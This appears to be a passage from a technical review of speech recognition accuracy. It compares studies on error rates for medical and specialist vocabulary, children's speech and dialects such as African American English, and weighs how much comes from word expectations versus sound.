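How much trouble a recogniser appears to have with medical terms depends heavily on which list of terms is used. Behling's list has no section for laboratory tests but does include "water" and "pain". On Eka, a set of recordings of accented English with Indian drug names, MedASR, a recogniser trained on doctors' dictation, had an error rate of 18.6% on the listed terms. This is close to its overall WER of 17.9%, which suggests that it has no special trouble with medical terms. But when Behling instead used terms picked out by a language-processing program, the rate rose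 to 28.5%. The four systems tested ranked in the same order on both lists for these recordings, so comparing systems on one list is safer than comparing percentages across studies.

### Dictated clinical notes

For *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (2026), O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues had one person read 100 surgical case reports aloud and ran the recordings through eight systems. The table leaves out the eighth, which used a language model to correct a finished transcript. Clinical terms are words from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for health records. A clinically significant error is one that a reader would not easily notice and that could affect a patient's care.

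| System | Overall WER | WER on clinical terms | WER on other words | Transcripts with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidi Health | 5.4% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 54% |
| GPT4o Transcribe | 9.3% | 19.4% | 9.6% | 53% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 48% |
| Tortus | 11.5% | 19.4% | 12.7% | 62% |
| Whisper | 11.7% | 21.5% | 12.7% | 44% |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8% | 10.7% | 14.6% | 68% |
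| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 14.9% | 24.0% | 16.6% | 68% |

Each error rate is a separately calculated median across the recordings, so the overall rate need not lie between the other two.

GPT4o Transcribe made twice as many errors on clinical terms as on other words. The same person read both in the same room, so an unfamiliar voice or a poor microphone cannot explain the difference. Heidi Health did equally well on both kinds of word, and Dragon Medical One, a dictation product trained for healthcare, did better on the clinical terms. The audio must therefore have contained enough information to identify most of these terms, even if their unusual sound sequences make them harder to hear. The other systems lacked experience of these words, though the study doesn't show whether they needed training on text or recordings that contained them.

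Training a speech recognition system on medical language does not prepare it equally well for every specialty. An earlier study by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025), *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, tested ten systems on 200 orthodontic notes. Dragon Medical One had an error rate of 29.9% on clinical terms and 26.2% on other words, so it showed no advantage with terms here. Nine of the ten systems did significantly worse on terms than on other words, and the exception again included a correction step.

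The orthodontic study also lists what the systems wrote instead. Some of the replacements are what a strong word prior would produce:

| Word spoken | Missed, all systems together | Examples of what they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| palatally (towards the roof of the mouth) | 63% | politically, politely |
| buccally (towards the cheek) | 53% | broccoli, Buckley |
| unerupted (still below the gum) | 44% | uninterrupted, unruptured |
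| cephalometric (of skull measurements) | 49% | cattle metric, Capim meric |
| skeletal | 38% | Seletto, sceledo |

"Politically" and "uninterrupted" are common words that sound roughly like the right ones. "Seletto" and "Capim meric" are not words and look more like phonetic spellings. "Skeletal" is not a rare word. The researchers don't count each type of error, so their examples don't show which is more common.

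Drug names also cause problems in other studies. According to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on clinical documentation, recognisers almost never correctly transcribed "metoprolol succinate", a heart drug. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* reports that 32.3% of characters were wrong in utterances containing a drug name, against 23.4% across all utterances. The 32.3% covers the whole utterance, so some of the extra errors may be in the words around the drug name.

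A specialised word prior can also make a mistake harder to notice, because the transcript still looks like a normal medical note. In the surgical study by O'Kane and colleagues, Dragon Medical One turned "esomeprazole", which reduces stomach acid, into "Xarelto", a blood thinner. Heidi Health turned "hypothyroidism" into "hyperthyroidism", the opposite condition.

But many of the clinically significant errors did not involve specialist vocabulary. Test results accounted for 30% of them and the type or dose of medicines for 13%, and the mistake was often in a number. One system changed a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, from 0.57 to 9.57. This helps explain why Heidi Health, with less than half of Whisper's WER, still had a clinically significant error in more of its transcripts. A term-level measure would miss a wrong number as easily as WER does. *WER is Unaware* (2025) uses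 a more direct test, in which people read the transcript and judge whether an error has no, minimal or significant clinical impact on their understanding of the patient's condition.

### Conversations between patients and nurses

Dictation is a favourable case, because one person speaks clearly into a microphone. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, studied home visits by nurses in New York, using 860 utterances from ten patients, five Black and five White. They compared Amazon's general recogniser with its medical one:

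| Measure | Amazon general | Amazon medical |
|---|---|---|
| Medical proper nouns missed, such as "Tylenol" | 61% (13 of 21) | 46% (10 of 21) |
| Other proper nouns missed, such as "Pennsylvania" | 53% (28 of 52) | 63% (33 of 52) |
| Median WER | 39% | 47% |

The medical recogniser did better on medical names and worse on everything else, as one would expect if its prior had shifted towards medicine. But its advantage on medical names was only three words, which could easily be chance. Of all 73 names, the general recogniser missed 41 and the medical one 43. The researchers think the medical version did worse overall because it was trained on the language of health professionals, while the speakers here were patients chatting at home.

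Behling's results show a similar trade-off on more data. On the doctors' side of the PriMock57 consultations, MedASR had an overall WER of 42.8%, about twice that of the general recognisers, but its error rate on medical terms was 24.5%, about the same as theirs. Conversation differs from dictation in speed and clarity as well as in wording, so a mismatched word prior may explain only part of MedASR's higher overall WER.

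Zolnoori and colleagues also found a racial gap that specialist words do not seem to explain. The general recogniser's median WER was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, yet error rates on proper nouns, medical or not, were higher for White patients. This evidence is weak because it comes from few names and speakers.

### Law, finance, software and air traffic control

Specialist speech is harder to recognise in some fields than in others. Piskala used the same four synthetic voices, two American and two British, to read sentences from four fields. The small version of Whisper had a WER of 2.3% on technology, 8.5% on law, 13.3% on finance and 15.8% on medicine. Because the voices were the same, most of that variation must come from the text, as in the experiment by Raissi and colleagues. Technology may be easy because so much of the internet is about it, but Piskala did not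 test this, and the sentences also differ in how many names and figures they contain.

*GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which tests real recordings from twelve fields, including law and medicine, reports that error rates across all words are generally lower than those on specialist terms and names, as in the invented prescription. On Chinese recordings, medicine was among the three fields with the lowest overall character error rates for Azure, Chirp 3 and ElevenLabs Scribe v2. Azure and Scribe v2 had about average error rates on law, at 6.4%, but Chirp 3's was 26.4%, so a field's difficulty also depends on the system.

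The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* treats rare terms as a weakness of ordinary training data and says they are prone to substitution or omission. Qwen's developers collected terms from many fields and synthesised speech containing them. The resulting model recognised more terms than two competitors in all 15 fields of an internal test, though the report acknowledges that other improvements may have contributed.

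*VoiceCodeBench* (2026) compared 19 systems on items that must be exactly right, such as commands, file paths and email addresses. WER was only weakly correlated with success on these items (−0.28, where −1 would mean that systems with a lower WER always did better). The system with the lowest WER came twelfth. Some of these failures are probably formatting errors, since a system can recognise every part of a web address and still write it wrongly.

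In air traffic control, the critical item is often the callsign, the name and number that identify an aircraft. *ATCCaps* (2026) reports a WER of 14.9% for a version of Whisper adapted to air traffic speech. Many of the remaining errors were in long callsigns and place names. Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 145 radio messages from Daytona Beach airport. Without adaptation, its WER was 66.8%. It wrote "shelter" for "Sheltair", a local aviation name, and "turn left Phoenix" for the routine instruction "turn left heading".

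Fine-tuning on 673 local recordings brought the WER down to 26.1%, and adding 288 synthetic messages brought it to 21.9%. But the number of complete callsigns recognised correctly fell from 79 to 76 out of 133, while correct runways rose from 61 to 66 out of 74. The drop in callsigns is too small to count as a real decline, but callsigns, which tell pilots whom an instruction is for, did not improve despite the sizeable reduction in WER. When Park and Yang repeated the comparison with five different random starting points, WER improved by an average of only 0.9 percentage points, and they did not recount the callsigns.

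Radio speech also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of unfamiliar words and unfamiliar sound outside the laboratory. Park and Yang varied the synthetic messages to see which features helped. With less varied phrasing, the WER was 22.5%, barely worse than before. When they removed the strongest interference from the audio, the WER rose to 29.0%. This suggests that training on bad radio sound helped more than training on varied wording, but the evidence is tentative. Each figure comes from a single training run, and completely clean synthetic speech gave 25.7%, better than speech with mild radio effects.

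## Children's speech: unfamiliar voices, pronunciations and sentences

Children sound different from the adults in most training data and also use different words, so it is harder to find the cause of a recogniser's mistakes for a child than for a specialist with an ordinary adult voice.

The most basic difference is that children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which moves the resonances that distinguish vowels to higher frequencies. Their voices are also higher-pitched, and their timing and articulation vary more, even when one child repeats the same word. When the acoustic evidence is weak, the recognizer's word expectations influence the transcript more, although they do not cause these differences.

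Young children are also learning to pronounce words. If a child says "pasketti" for "spaghetti", a word prior usually helps, because "pasketti" is not a word and "spaghetti" is a common one. The prior is less reliable when the mispronunciation is another real word, such as "wing" for "ring", because then only the rest of the sentence can indicate which word the child meant.

A word prior can directly explain errors that come from children's choice of words and grammar. A child may say "I goed there", restart a sentence twice or mention a toy whose name doesn't appear in books. A prior learned from adult text gives all of these a low probability, however clearly the child speaks. *Transfer Learning from Adult to Children for Speech Recognition* (2018) reports earlier findings that language models trained on children's speech worked better than adult ones, and that children's disfluencies decline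 until about age 13.

### Error rates by age and dialect

In mid-2025 DrivenData, which runs data science competitions, used four collections of children's speech to test two recognisers: the medium version of Whisper, and KidWhisper, a version fine-tuned on children's recordings.

| Collection | Children | Age or school year | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis Weismer | 131 | 2.5 to 5.5 years | Talking with adults in a laboratory |
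| Cameron | 40 | 3 to 5 years | Telling stories, in several dialects |
| JIBO Kids | 110 | Pre-kindergarten to grade 1 | Naming letters and digits, and talking with a robot |
| My Science Tutor (MyST) | 1,371 | Grades 3 to 5 | Talking with a virtual science tutor |

*Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, October 2026) reported word error rates (WER) of 13–17% for children in grades 3 to 5 and 70–76% for toddlers and preschoolers. The best recognisers at the time scored 6–7% on standard adult tests, but closer to 15–30% on everyday adult speech. The older children also did a different task with different vocabulary, because all the recordings from grades 3 to 5 come from MyST. KidWhisper's training data also included MyST recordings.

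The Cameron collection records each child's dialect. Whisper's WER was 73% for children who spoke African American English and 55% for the others, while KidWhisper's rates were 66% and 49%. Only 20 of the children spoke African American English, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Because the children were telling stories in their own words, the gap could come from pronunciation, vocabulary, grammar or all three. Both recognisers are based on a model from 2022, and DrivenData has since released its own "Pasketti" models for children's speech.

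Newer results show that children's speech is still difficult to recognise even after fine-tuning. In *ChildVox*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five recognisers and got error rates of 14.8% to 17.0% on MyST and 40.2% to 59.9% on conversations recorded during autism assessments. The large version of Whisper did best on both. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports that adults are easier to recognise in such conversations, so the recording conditions and the topic cannot fully explain the errors. Among the children, error rates were higher for those with more severe autism symptoms, but at the same severity they were similar for children above and below the age of eight.

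Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned two models with LLM decoders on a smaller, mixed set of children's recordings. On MyST speech, Qwen2-Audio had a WER of 13.3%, close to the large Whisper's 12.8%, while Audio Flamingo 3 had 27.4%. When one child explained that an electromagnet would be impossible without electricity, Audio Flamingo 3 wrote "The electromagnet is not working," a fluent sentence on the right topic that the child did not say. Qwen2-Audio's result suggests that an LLM decoder does not have to make such errors.

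### How much comes from sound

Recognisers that output phonemes have less opportunity to use expectations about words. *End-to-end acoustic modelling for phone recognition of young readers* (2021) reports that such recognisers, when trained on adults, still had phoneme error rates 51 percentage points higher on average for children than for adults. *Towards few-shot isolated word reading assessment* (2025) used an encoder's representations of the sound to judge whether someone had read a single word correctly. This also worked less well for children than for adults, especially with words that sound alike.

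A recogniser's word expectations may hide some of its difficulty recognising children's speech sounds. *Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13 reading aloud. The best phoneme recogniser had an error rate of 23.1% for the children and 6.3% for adults, a ratio of 3.7. Whisper's word error rate was 9.8% for the children and 6.7% for adults, a ratio of only 1.5. The children were reading ordinary written sentences, so Whisper's word expectations could have compensated for many unclear sounds. The comparison is rough because the two recognisers differ in other ways and the adult recordings come from another collection.

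Recognition also improves with age when the words stay the same. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) used recordings of children from kindergarten to grade 5 speaking from one set of prompts. Whisper's WER fell from 84.6% in kindergarten to 18.7% in grade 5. As with the identical sentences in Fair-Speech, this improvement must start with how the speakers sound.

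The word prior may still have added to the kindergarten errors. Whisper inserted 47 words for every 100 in the correct transcript, compared with 12 for wav2vec2, a CTC recogniser with no decoder. Whisper's decoder may have been filling in text when it could not recognise the child's words. But MMS, which also has no decoder, inserted 53, so a strong word prior is not the only possible cause. The researchers do not say which words the recognisers inserted.

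From grade 6, the prompts were mostly single words. Although the children were older, Whisper's WER rose to 30.3% and wav2vec2's rose from 22.3% to 64.6%. A language model cannot use neighbouring words to predict a word spoken alone. However, wav2vec2 should have had weaker word expectations than Whisper, and so been affected less, which suggests that losing the surrounding sound also hurt recognition.

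Singh and colleagues estimated that the number of words in a recording and the child's age had the largest effects on errors, followed by pronunciation and background noise. They also measured how rare each prompt's words were in adult text, but did not list the average effect of rarity alongside the others. They found that rarity was more closely related to pronunciation scores than age was. Children may struggle to pronounce the same words that a prior learned from adult text makes unlikely, so comparing errors on rare and common words would mix the two causes.

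### Changing the language model while keeping the audio

Changing only the language model, as Raissi and colleagues did with biomedical speech, can also isolate the effect of word expectations on the recognition of children's speech. *End-to-End Neural Systems for Automatic Children Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar and Narayanan, 2021) did this with recognisers trained on about 55,000 hours of audiobooks. The first language model was built from four-word sequences in books. Mixing in a second model, built from transcripts of children talking to the MyST tutor, cut perplexity on new MyST transcripts from 575 to 93. The table shows word error rates for the paper's three CTC recognisers on MyST and on OGI Kids, a separate collection in which about 1,100 children from kindergarten to grade 10 answered questions.

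| Recordings | CTC recogniser | No language model | Books | Books and MyST transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyST | ResNet | 28.3% | 28.9% | 24.9% |
| MyST | TDS | 29.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| MyST | Transformer | 25.5% | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| OGI Kids | ResNet | 38.0% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| OGI Kids | TDS | 38.2% | 37.2% | 39.8% |
| OGI Kids | Transformer | 54.3% | 58.7% | 56.5% |

On MyST, the children's text lowered word error rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, a small gain given the large drop in perplexity. It gave no consistent benefit on OGI Kids, even though perplexity there fell from 282 to 171.

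Fine-tuning the transformer on 198 hours of MyST recordings helped much more. Its WER on MyST fell from 25.5% to 16.0% without an external language model, and adding the mixed language model raised it to 16.7%. Shivakumar and Narayanan conclude that the difference in sound is the main problem. Some of the improvement could also come from words, because fine-tuning exposes the network to what children say to a science tutor. But in their silenced-word test, Zhao and Bell found at most a weak internal language model in CTC recognisers, so sound more likely explains most of the improvement.

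One encoder-decoder recogniser was far more sensitive to the language model. With the same audio and acoustic model, adding the book model to the transformer version raised WER on MyST from 29.0% to 39.3%, and mixing in children's text lowered it to 27.8%. But with the ResNet version, the children's text raised WER from 36.7% to 41.3%. The results may therefore depend on how the search combines the scores as well as on the language model's word probabilities.

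In a narrower test, reported in *Automatic Speech Recognition Tuned for Child Speech in the Classroom*, Southwell, Ward and colleagues used a language model to help choose among up to 17 candidate transcripts that Whisper produced for each recording. They trained the language model on text from other lessons and tutoring sessions, with or without transcripts from the collections they were testing. With GPT-2 as the language model, adding those transcripts lowered WER from 13.7% to 13.6% on MyST and from 43.7% to 43.0% on small-group tutoring. WER on noisy classroom recordings stayed at 56.0%.

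This is weak evidence about the prior inside Whisper, because that prior had already shaped the list of candidates. The tuning also gave the language model very little weight on MyST and the tutoring recordings. Even choosing the best candidate every time would have left a WER of 40.0% in the classroom, so no language model used in this way could have corrected most of those errors.

Words seem to matter more in a study of much younger children. Jacobs, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives*, worked with four- and five-year-olds who told stories about a series of pictures. They fine-tuned Whisper on five minutes of this speech and then tried adding recordings of adults:

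| Added to five minutes of children's speech | WER, Afrikaans | WER, isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 80.4% |
| Over 50 hours of adults reading, mostly from government documents | 42.6% | 73.9% |
| 30 minutes of one adult reading transcripts of children's stories | 33.7% | 70.2% |
| The same 30 minutes, plus a copy converted to child-like voices | 31.6% | 68.1% |

Half an hour of an adult speaking children's sentences improved accuracy more than 50 hours of official prose did. Jacobs and colleagues therefore attribute most of the improvement to training on more of the children's language. Converting the five minutes of children's speech into other children's voices did not improve accuracy.

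The recogniser still needed recordings of real children. Without the five minutes of their speech, the best Afrikaans result worsened from 31.6% to 53.9%. The benefit of matching text may be unusually large here, because every child described the same kinds of pictures and Whisper's training data included only 4.1 hours of Afrikaans and no isiXhosa. The researchers also retrained the whole network, so this experiment isolates the word prior less well than changing an external language model does.

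### Words from one child's home

MyST transcripts may have done little for the children in OGI Kids because children do not all talk about the same things. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) measured how much the language in children's homes differs. They trained small language models on 100,000 words each from the homes of 16 children, using transcripts of what the child and the people around them said. They tested each model on new transcripts from all 16 homes.

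Every model predicted words best in the home of the child it was trained on. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, so perplexity was about 1.7 times as high on the other homes. Words absent from a model's training data made up only 6.2% of the test words but accounted for 94.8% of the advantage. They included names, household expressions and words for unusual objects, along with some transcription errors. Models give such words low probability, and speech from an unfamiliar home contains more of them.

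The advantage was just as large when Feng and Frank tested only what other people said around the child, so it does not depend on the child's own way of speaking. The models also differed little on tests of grammar. If a recogniser's word prior causes errors for a particular child, those errors may therefore be mainly in the names of people and things in that child's life, few of which would appear in a general collection of children's speech.

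The study did not test speech recognition, so it does not show how many errors these words would cause. The training data of a recogniser trained on billions of words would include many of the words that were new to these small models. The recogniser can still give a pet's name a low probability, especially if the name sounds like a common word.

### The intended word or the word as pronounced

When a child asks a voice assistant for a "pasketti" recipe, the recogniser should write "spaghetti". In a speech screening, the transcript should keep the child's pronunciation, because a therapist needs to know which sounds the child left out or moved. Similarly, if the word on the page in a reading test is "house" and the child reads "horse", a recogniser that writes "house" hides the mistake. A stronger word prior can therefore make a recogniser better for dictation but worse for assessment. Correcting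 the transcript afterwards with an LLM carries the same risk.

Word error rate also depends on whether the reference transcript records what the child meant or what the child pronounced. If a child mispronounces "spaghetti" and the recogniser outputs the standard word, the output is correct under the first kind of transcript but an error under the second. Researchers therefore have to choose one kind before comparing recognisers.

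In the Dutch recordings that Gao and colleagues used, Whisper's transcripts contained only 58% as many reading errors as the children had made. Among the misread attempts that Whisper transcribed wrongly, it left out 202 and replaced only 24 with the correct word, whereas the CTC recogniser wav2vec2 left out 22 and corrected 51. Whisper perhaps omits these attempts because the transcripts it was trained on seldom include false starts. If the child then reads the word correctly, the omission makes the transcript look like fluent reading.

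Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, asked when a transcript of a child reading aloud is safe to accept without a human check. They accepted a transcript only if it exactly matched the prompt, the text on the page. They tested this rule on two Dutch collections: JASMIN, clean recordings of children aged 7 to 11, and DART, noisier recordings of third-graders mostly reading single words. With the medium Whisper model fine-tuned on about eight hours of JASMIN speech, 651 of 1,550 JASMIN transcripts matched the prompt. The child had read correctly in 640 of those cases and made a mistake in the other 11, a precision of 98.3%.

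This does not mean that the recogniser missed 1.7% of the reading mistakes. Precision is a share of the matching transcripts, so it depends partly on how many children read correctly in the first place. Suppose 980 of 1,000 children read a sentence correctly and a useless recogniser prints the prompt every time. Its precision is 98%, yet it misses all 20 mistakes. The share of misread recordings that pass as correct is

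missed share = misread recordings whose transcript matches the prompt / all misread recordings

In JASMIN, children misread 830 of the 1,550 prompts, so the missed share is 11/830, or 1.3%. The published precision and recall give the same figure for the other systems:

| Collection and recogniser | Precision | Misread recordings that passed as correct | Correct readings that did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
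| JASMIN, Whisper large | 80.1% | about 106 of 830 (12.8%) | about 292 of 720 (41%) |
| JASMIN, Whisper large with a prompt of children's phrases | 89.2% | about 52 of 830 (6.3%) | about 290 of 720 (40%) |
| JASMIN, Whisper medium, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 11 of 830 (1.3%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| DART, Whisper medium, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 3 of 1,063 (0.3%) | 859 of 1,280 (67%) |

The first two rows come closest to showing the effect of a word prior, because they use the same recordings and network and differ only in the text given to Whisper beforehand. That text consisted of Dutch children's phrases, including misspelled words, and encouraged Whisper to transcribe the words as spoken. It halved the number of mistakes that passed as correct and barely changed the number of mismatched correct readings. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) describes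 a similar method that uses text with generated mistakes.

The missed share in DART is low because the recogniser transcribed so much of this speech wrongly that few transcripts matched the prompt, whether or not the child had made a mistake. A teacher who treated every mismatch as a reading mistake would mark two thirds of the correct readings as wrong. Lathouwers and colleagues designed the method to pick out recordings that need no human check, and it is useful for that, but it cannot assess a child's reading by itself.

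The missed share also counts whole recordings rather than individual mistakes. If a child misreads two words and the recogniser corrects one of them, the transcript still differs from the prompt, so the recording counts as caught. The same happens if the recogniser corrects the child's mistake but gets another word wrong. The share of individual mistakes that the recogniser corrected or left out could therefore be higher than 1.3%. The JASMIN results may also be slightly too favourable, because recordings of the same child could appear in both the training and test sets.

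Reading tests usually have to identify which words were misread. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (2025) describes a version of Whisper that receives the passage as a prompt and learns to mark words that the reader omits, substitutes or inserts. Speech screening has to identify errors in individual sounds. In *PEDBench*, Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on this task, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, and found none reliable, even when adult actors or a synthesiser produced the errors clearly. The models also often marked correct sounds as wrong.

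On CMU Kids, an older collection of children's speech, the best model accepted 24% of the mispronounced sounds as correct and rejected 12% of the correct ones. When trained annotators re-transcribed 100 of the recordings, they accepted 21% and rejected 5%. Because people disagree about some of these sounds, no recogniser could match the reference transcripts perfectly.

Shi and colleagues did not run the commercial models on CMU Kids because of its licence, but they did run them on adults with non-native accents. Gemini accepted 72% of the mispronounced sounds as correct, and ZIPA-CTC-NS, a CTC model built only to recognise phonemes, accepted 74%. If an LLM's expectations about words were the main obstacle, Gemini should have accepted more than the phoneme recogniser. Expectations may still play a part, since a phoneme recogniser can also learn which sounds usually follow each other, but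 they need not come from a large language model.

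## Accents and dialects: how much of the error gap comes from word expectations

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own words and grammar. In Newcastle, in north-east England, many people pronounce "like" almost as "lake", which is an accent feature. Some also say "bairn" for "child" or "they've broke it" for "they've broken it", which are dialect features. An unfamiliar accent weakens the acoustic evidence, while unfamiliar words and grammar have a low probability under the word prior. Most people who use a dialect's words also have its accent, so a high word error rate (WER) for them could come from either their pronunciation or their wording.

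### Two ways to measure a gap

The error gap (the difference between two WERs) and the error ratio (one divided by the other) can move in opposite directions. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 20% for speakers of a dialect and 10% for everyone else, and its replacement has WERs of 9% and 3%. The gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to 6, but the ratio has risen from 2 to 3. In a 1,000-word transcript, a dialect speaker now has 90 errors to correct instead of 200, while other speakers have 30 instead of 100.

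Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared two Dutch recognisers. They trained one on recordings of adult native speakers, and the other on the same recordings plus copies at different speeds and with parts of the sound masked. On read speech, the added copies reduced the word error rate (WER) for adult native speakers from 9.5% to 6.9%. The average WER for five other groups, including children and non-native speakers, fell from 40.0% to 37.2%. The error gap hardly changed, going from 30.5 to 30.3 percentage points, but the error ratio rose from 4.2 to 5.4.

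A small gap can also mean that a recogniser works badly for everybody. In the same study, a small version of Whisper had a gap of only 1.6 points on conversational speech, because its WER for the standard speakers was already 54.1%.

### Identical phrases, different voices

The best-known study of the causes is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran interview excerpts from 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched by speaker age, gender and excerpt length, through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The researchers treat a transcript as no longer useful when its WER is above 50%, which was the case for 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts and 1.6% of the white speakers' excerpts.

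Koenecke and colleagues first examined whether missing vocabulary caused the gap. They approximated each recogniser's vocabulary by listing every word it had produced in the study. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used. Missing vocabulary therefore could not explain the gap, although a word can be on a recogniser's list and still have a very low prior probability.

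They next compared perplexity. The companies did not publish their language models, so the researchers used three public ones and assumed that the commercial models had similar statistical properties:

| Language model | Perplexity, Black speakers | Perplexity, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

The Black speakers' words were easier for all three models to predict. The researchers think this is at least partly because these speakers used fewer different words, 5,651 against 6,280. This smaller vocabulary is specific to these interviews and could hide a mismatch in grammar. Speakers of African American English can leave out forms of "be", as in "he a pastor". GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for that phrase and 67 for "he's a pastor". For "where they from?" it was 570, against 20 with "are" included. But for "we able to fight for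 the cause" it was 54, against 51 for the standard version, so the penalty varies widely between sentences.

The last test held the words constant by using 206 pairs of identical short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", with one phrase in each pair said by a Black speaker and the other by a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age. The table compares the results with those for the full set of excerpts. The five-system figures for identical phrases are simple averages of the published rates.

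| Recogniser and material | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Error gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five systems, all excerpts | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Five systems, identical phrases | 19% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Microsoft, all excerpts | 27% | 15% | 12 points | 1.8 |
| Microsoft, identical phrases | 13% | 7% | 6 points | 1.9 |
| Apple, all excerpts | 45% | 23% | 22 points | 2.0 |
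| Apple, identical phrases | 28% | 12% | 16 points | 2.3 |

Koenecke and colleagues describe the racial gap as equally large on identical phrases, and conclude that it comes mainly from the recognisers' acoustic models. Their description fits the ratio between the two groups' error rates, and by that measure word expectations explain none of the gap. But the difference between the rates shrank by about 6 of the original 16 points, so word expectations could explain more than a third of it. That estimate is probably too high, because the short phrases were easier for everyone, and the white speakers' WER also fell by half.

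The choice of phrases also limits the conclusion. The researchers used only phrases that people in both groups had said, which excludes most of the grammar particular to African American English. The test therefore shows that a difference in sound is enough to double the error rate, but not how much unfamiliar grammar adds where it occurs. Neither this test nor the identical sentences in Fair-Speech rule out a contribution from the word prior.

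### Similar voices, different grammar

In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) kept the speakers much the same and varied the grammar. They studied habitual "be", which African American English uses for things that happen regularly. "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. The word sounds the same as the "be" in "I will be going" or "be quiet", so a recogniser that can transcribe one should be able to transcribe the other.

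The nearest standard sentence to "I be in my office", which describes a habit, is "I'll be in my office", and the sound that separates them is easy to miss. In an invented example, suppose the audio fits "I be" better than "I'll be" by 3 to 1, but "I'll be" is 60 times as likely based on the training text. The recogniser then scores "I'll be" as 20 times as likely overall, and produces a fluent transcript that describes a plan instead of a habit.

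Martin and Tang collected 376 habitual uses of "be" and 2,974 other uses from more than 100 hours of interviews with African American speakers. They tested Google's commercial recogniser and the open-source DeepSpeech on single utterances and on whole speaking turns. An output counted as correct only if it kept the grammatical sense of "be", so writing "I'll be" for a habitual "I be" was an error. The table shows how often each recogniser was right.

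| Recogniser | Audio supplied | Habitual "be" | Other uses of "be" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Utterance | 33% | 72% |
| Google | Whole turn | 29% | 77% |
| DeepSpeech | Utterance | 8% | 39% |
| DeepSpeech | Whole turn | 15% | 49% |

The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the individual speaker, speech rate, background noise and the number of errors in the surrounding words. Accent alone does not easily explain it, because the same group of speakers produced both kinds of "be". With more context, Google's system did better on ordinary "be" and slightly worse on habitual "be", which also suggests an effect of word expectations. However, DeepSpeech did better on both with more context, and Google's decline was only about 16 of the 376 cases.

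Some of the difference arises because ordinary "be" often follows "to", "will" or "might", so a recogniser can predict it and write it correctly even when the sound is poor. Habitual "be" has few such cues. Finding out how often the prior replaced a clearly heard habitual "be" would require running the same recordings with different language models.

Words next to habitual "be" had more errors too. In Google's transcripts of single utterances, WER was 55% for the words before it and 48% for those after it, compared with 37% and 35% around other uses of "be". Much of this could be because errors cluster. Once Martin and Tang controlled for whether the recogniser had got "be" right, the remaining effect was small, and it disappeared in Google's transcripts of whole turns.

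### How often unfamiliar grammar occurs

Martin and Tang's result is compatible with Koenecke and colleagues' because a construction can be very hard for a recogniser yet too rare to affect the average much. The 376 habitual uses amount to fewer than four per hour of recordings.

Another part of the study by Koenecke and colleagues gives a rough limit on how much grammar as a whole could contribute. A linguist marked the features of African American English in 150 of the Black speakers' excerpts. The average excerpt had 47 words, with 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features, or about one grammatical feature in every 94 words. If each grammatical feature caused an extra error, grammar would add 1.1 percentage points to WER, or about 2 if each also caused an error in a neighbouring word, compared with a gap of 16 points.

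Pronunciation features occur about 7 times per 100 words, so they have far more opportunities to cause errors. Even if each one caused an error, they would not account for the whole gap. The rest may come from errors on one word that cause errors on others, or from rhythm and pitch, which a count of individual features could miss.

The calculation leaves out unfamiliar vocabulary and the prior's influence on words whose sounds the recogniser identifies poorly. It also describes an average speaker, and speakers differ widely. In Rochester, New York, the linguist marked 4.7 dialect features per 100 words, and the median WER was 20%, close to that of the white speakers. In Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina, the figures were 19 features and 38%. The link between dialect and errors is plausible, but the feature counts combine pronunciation with grammar, and the Princeville interviews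 were older recordings on cassette tape.

### Sorting errors by what the speaker said

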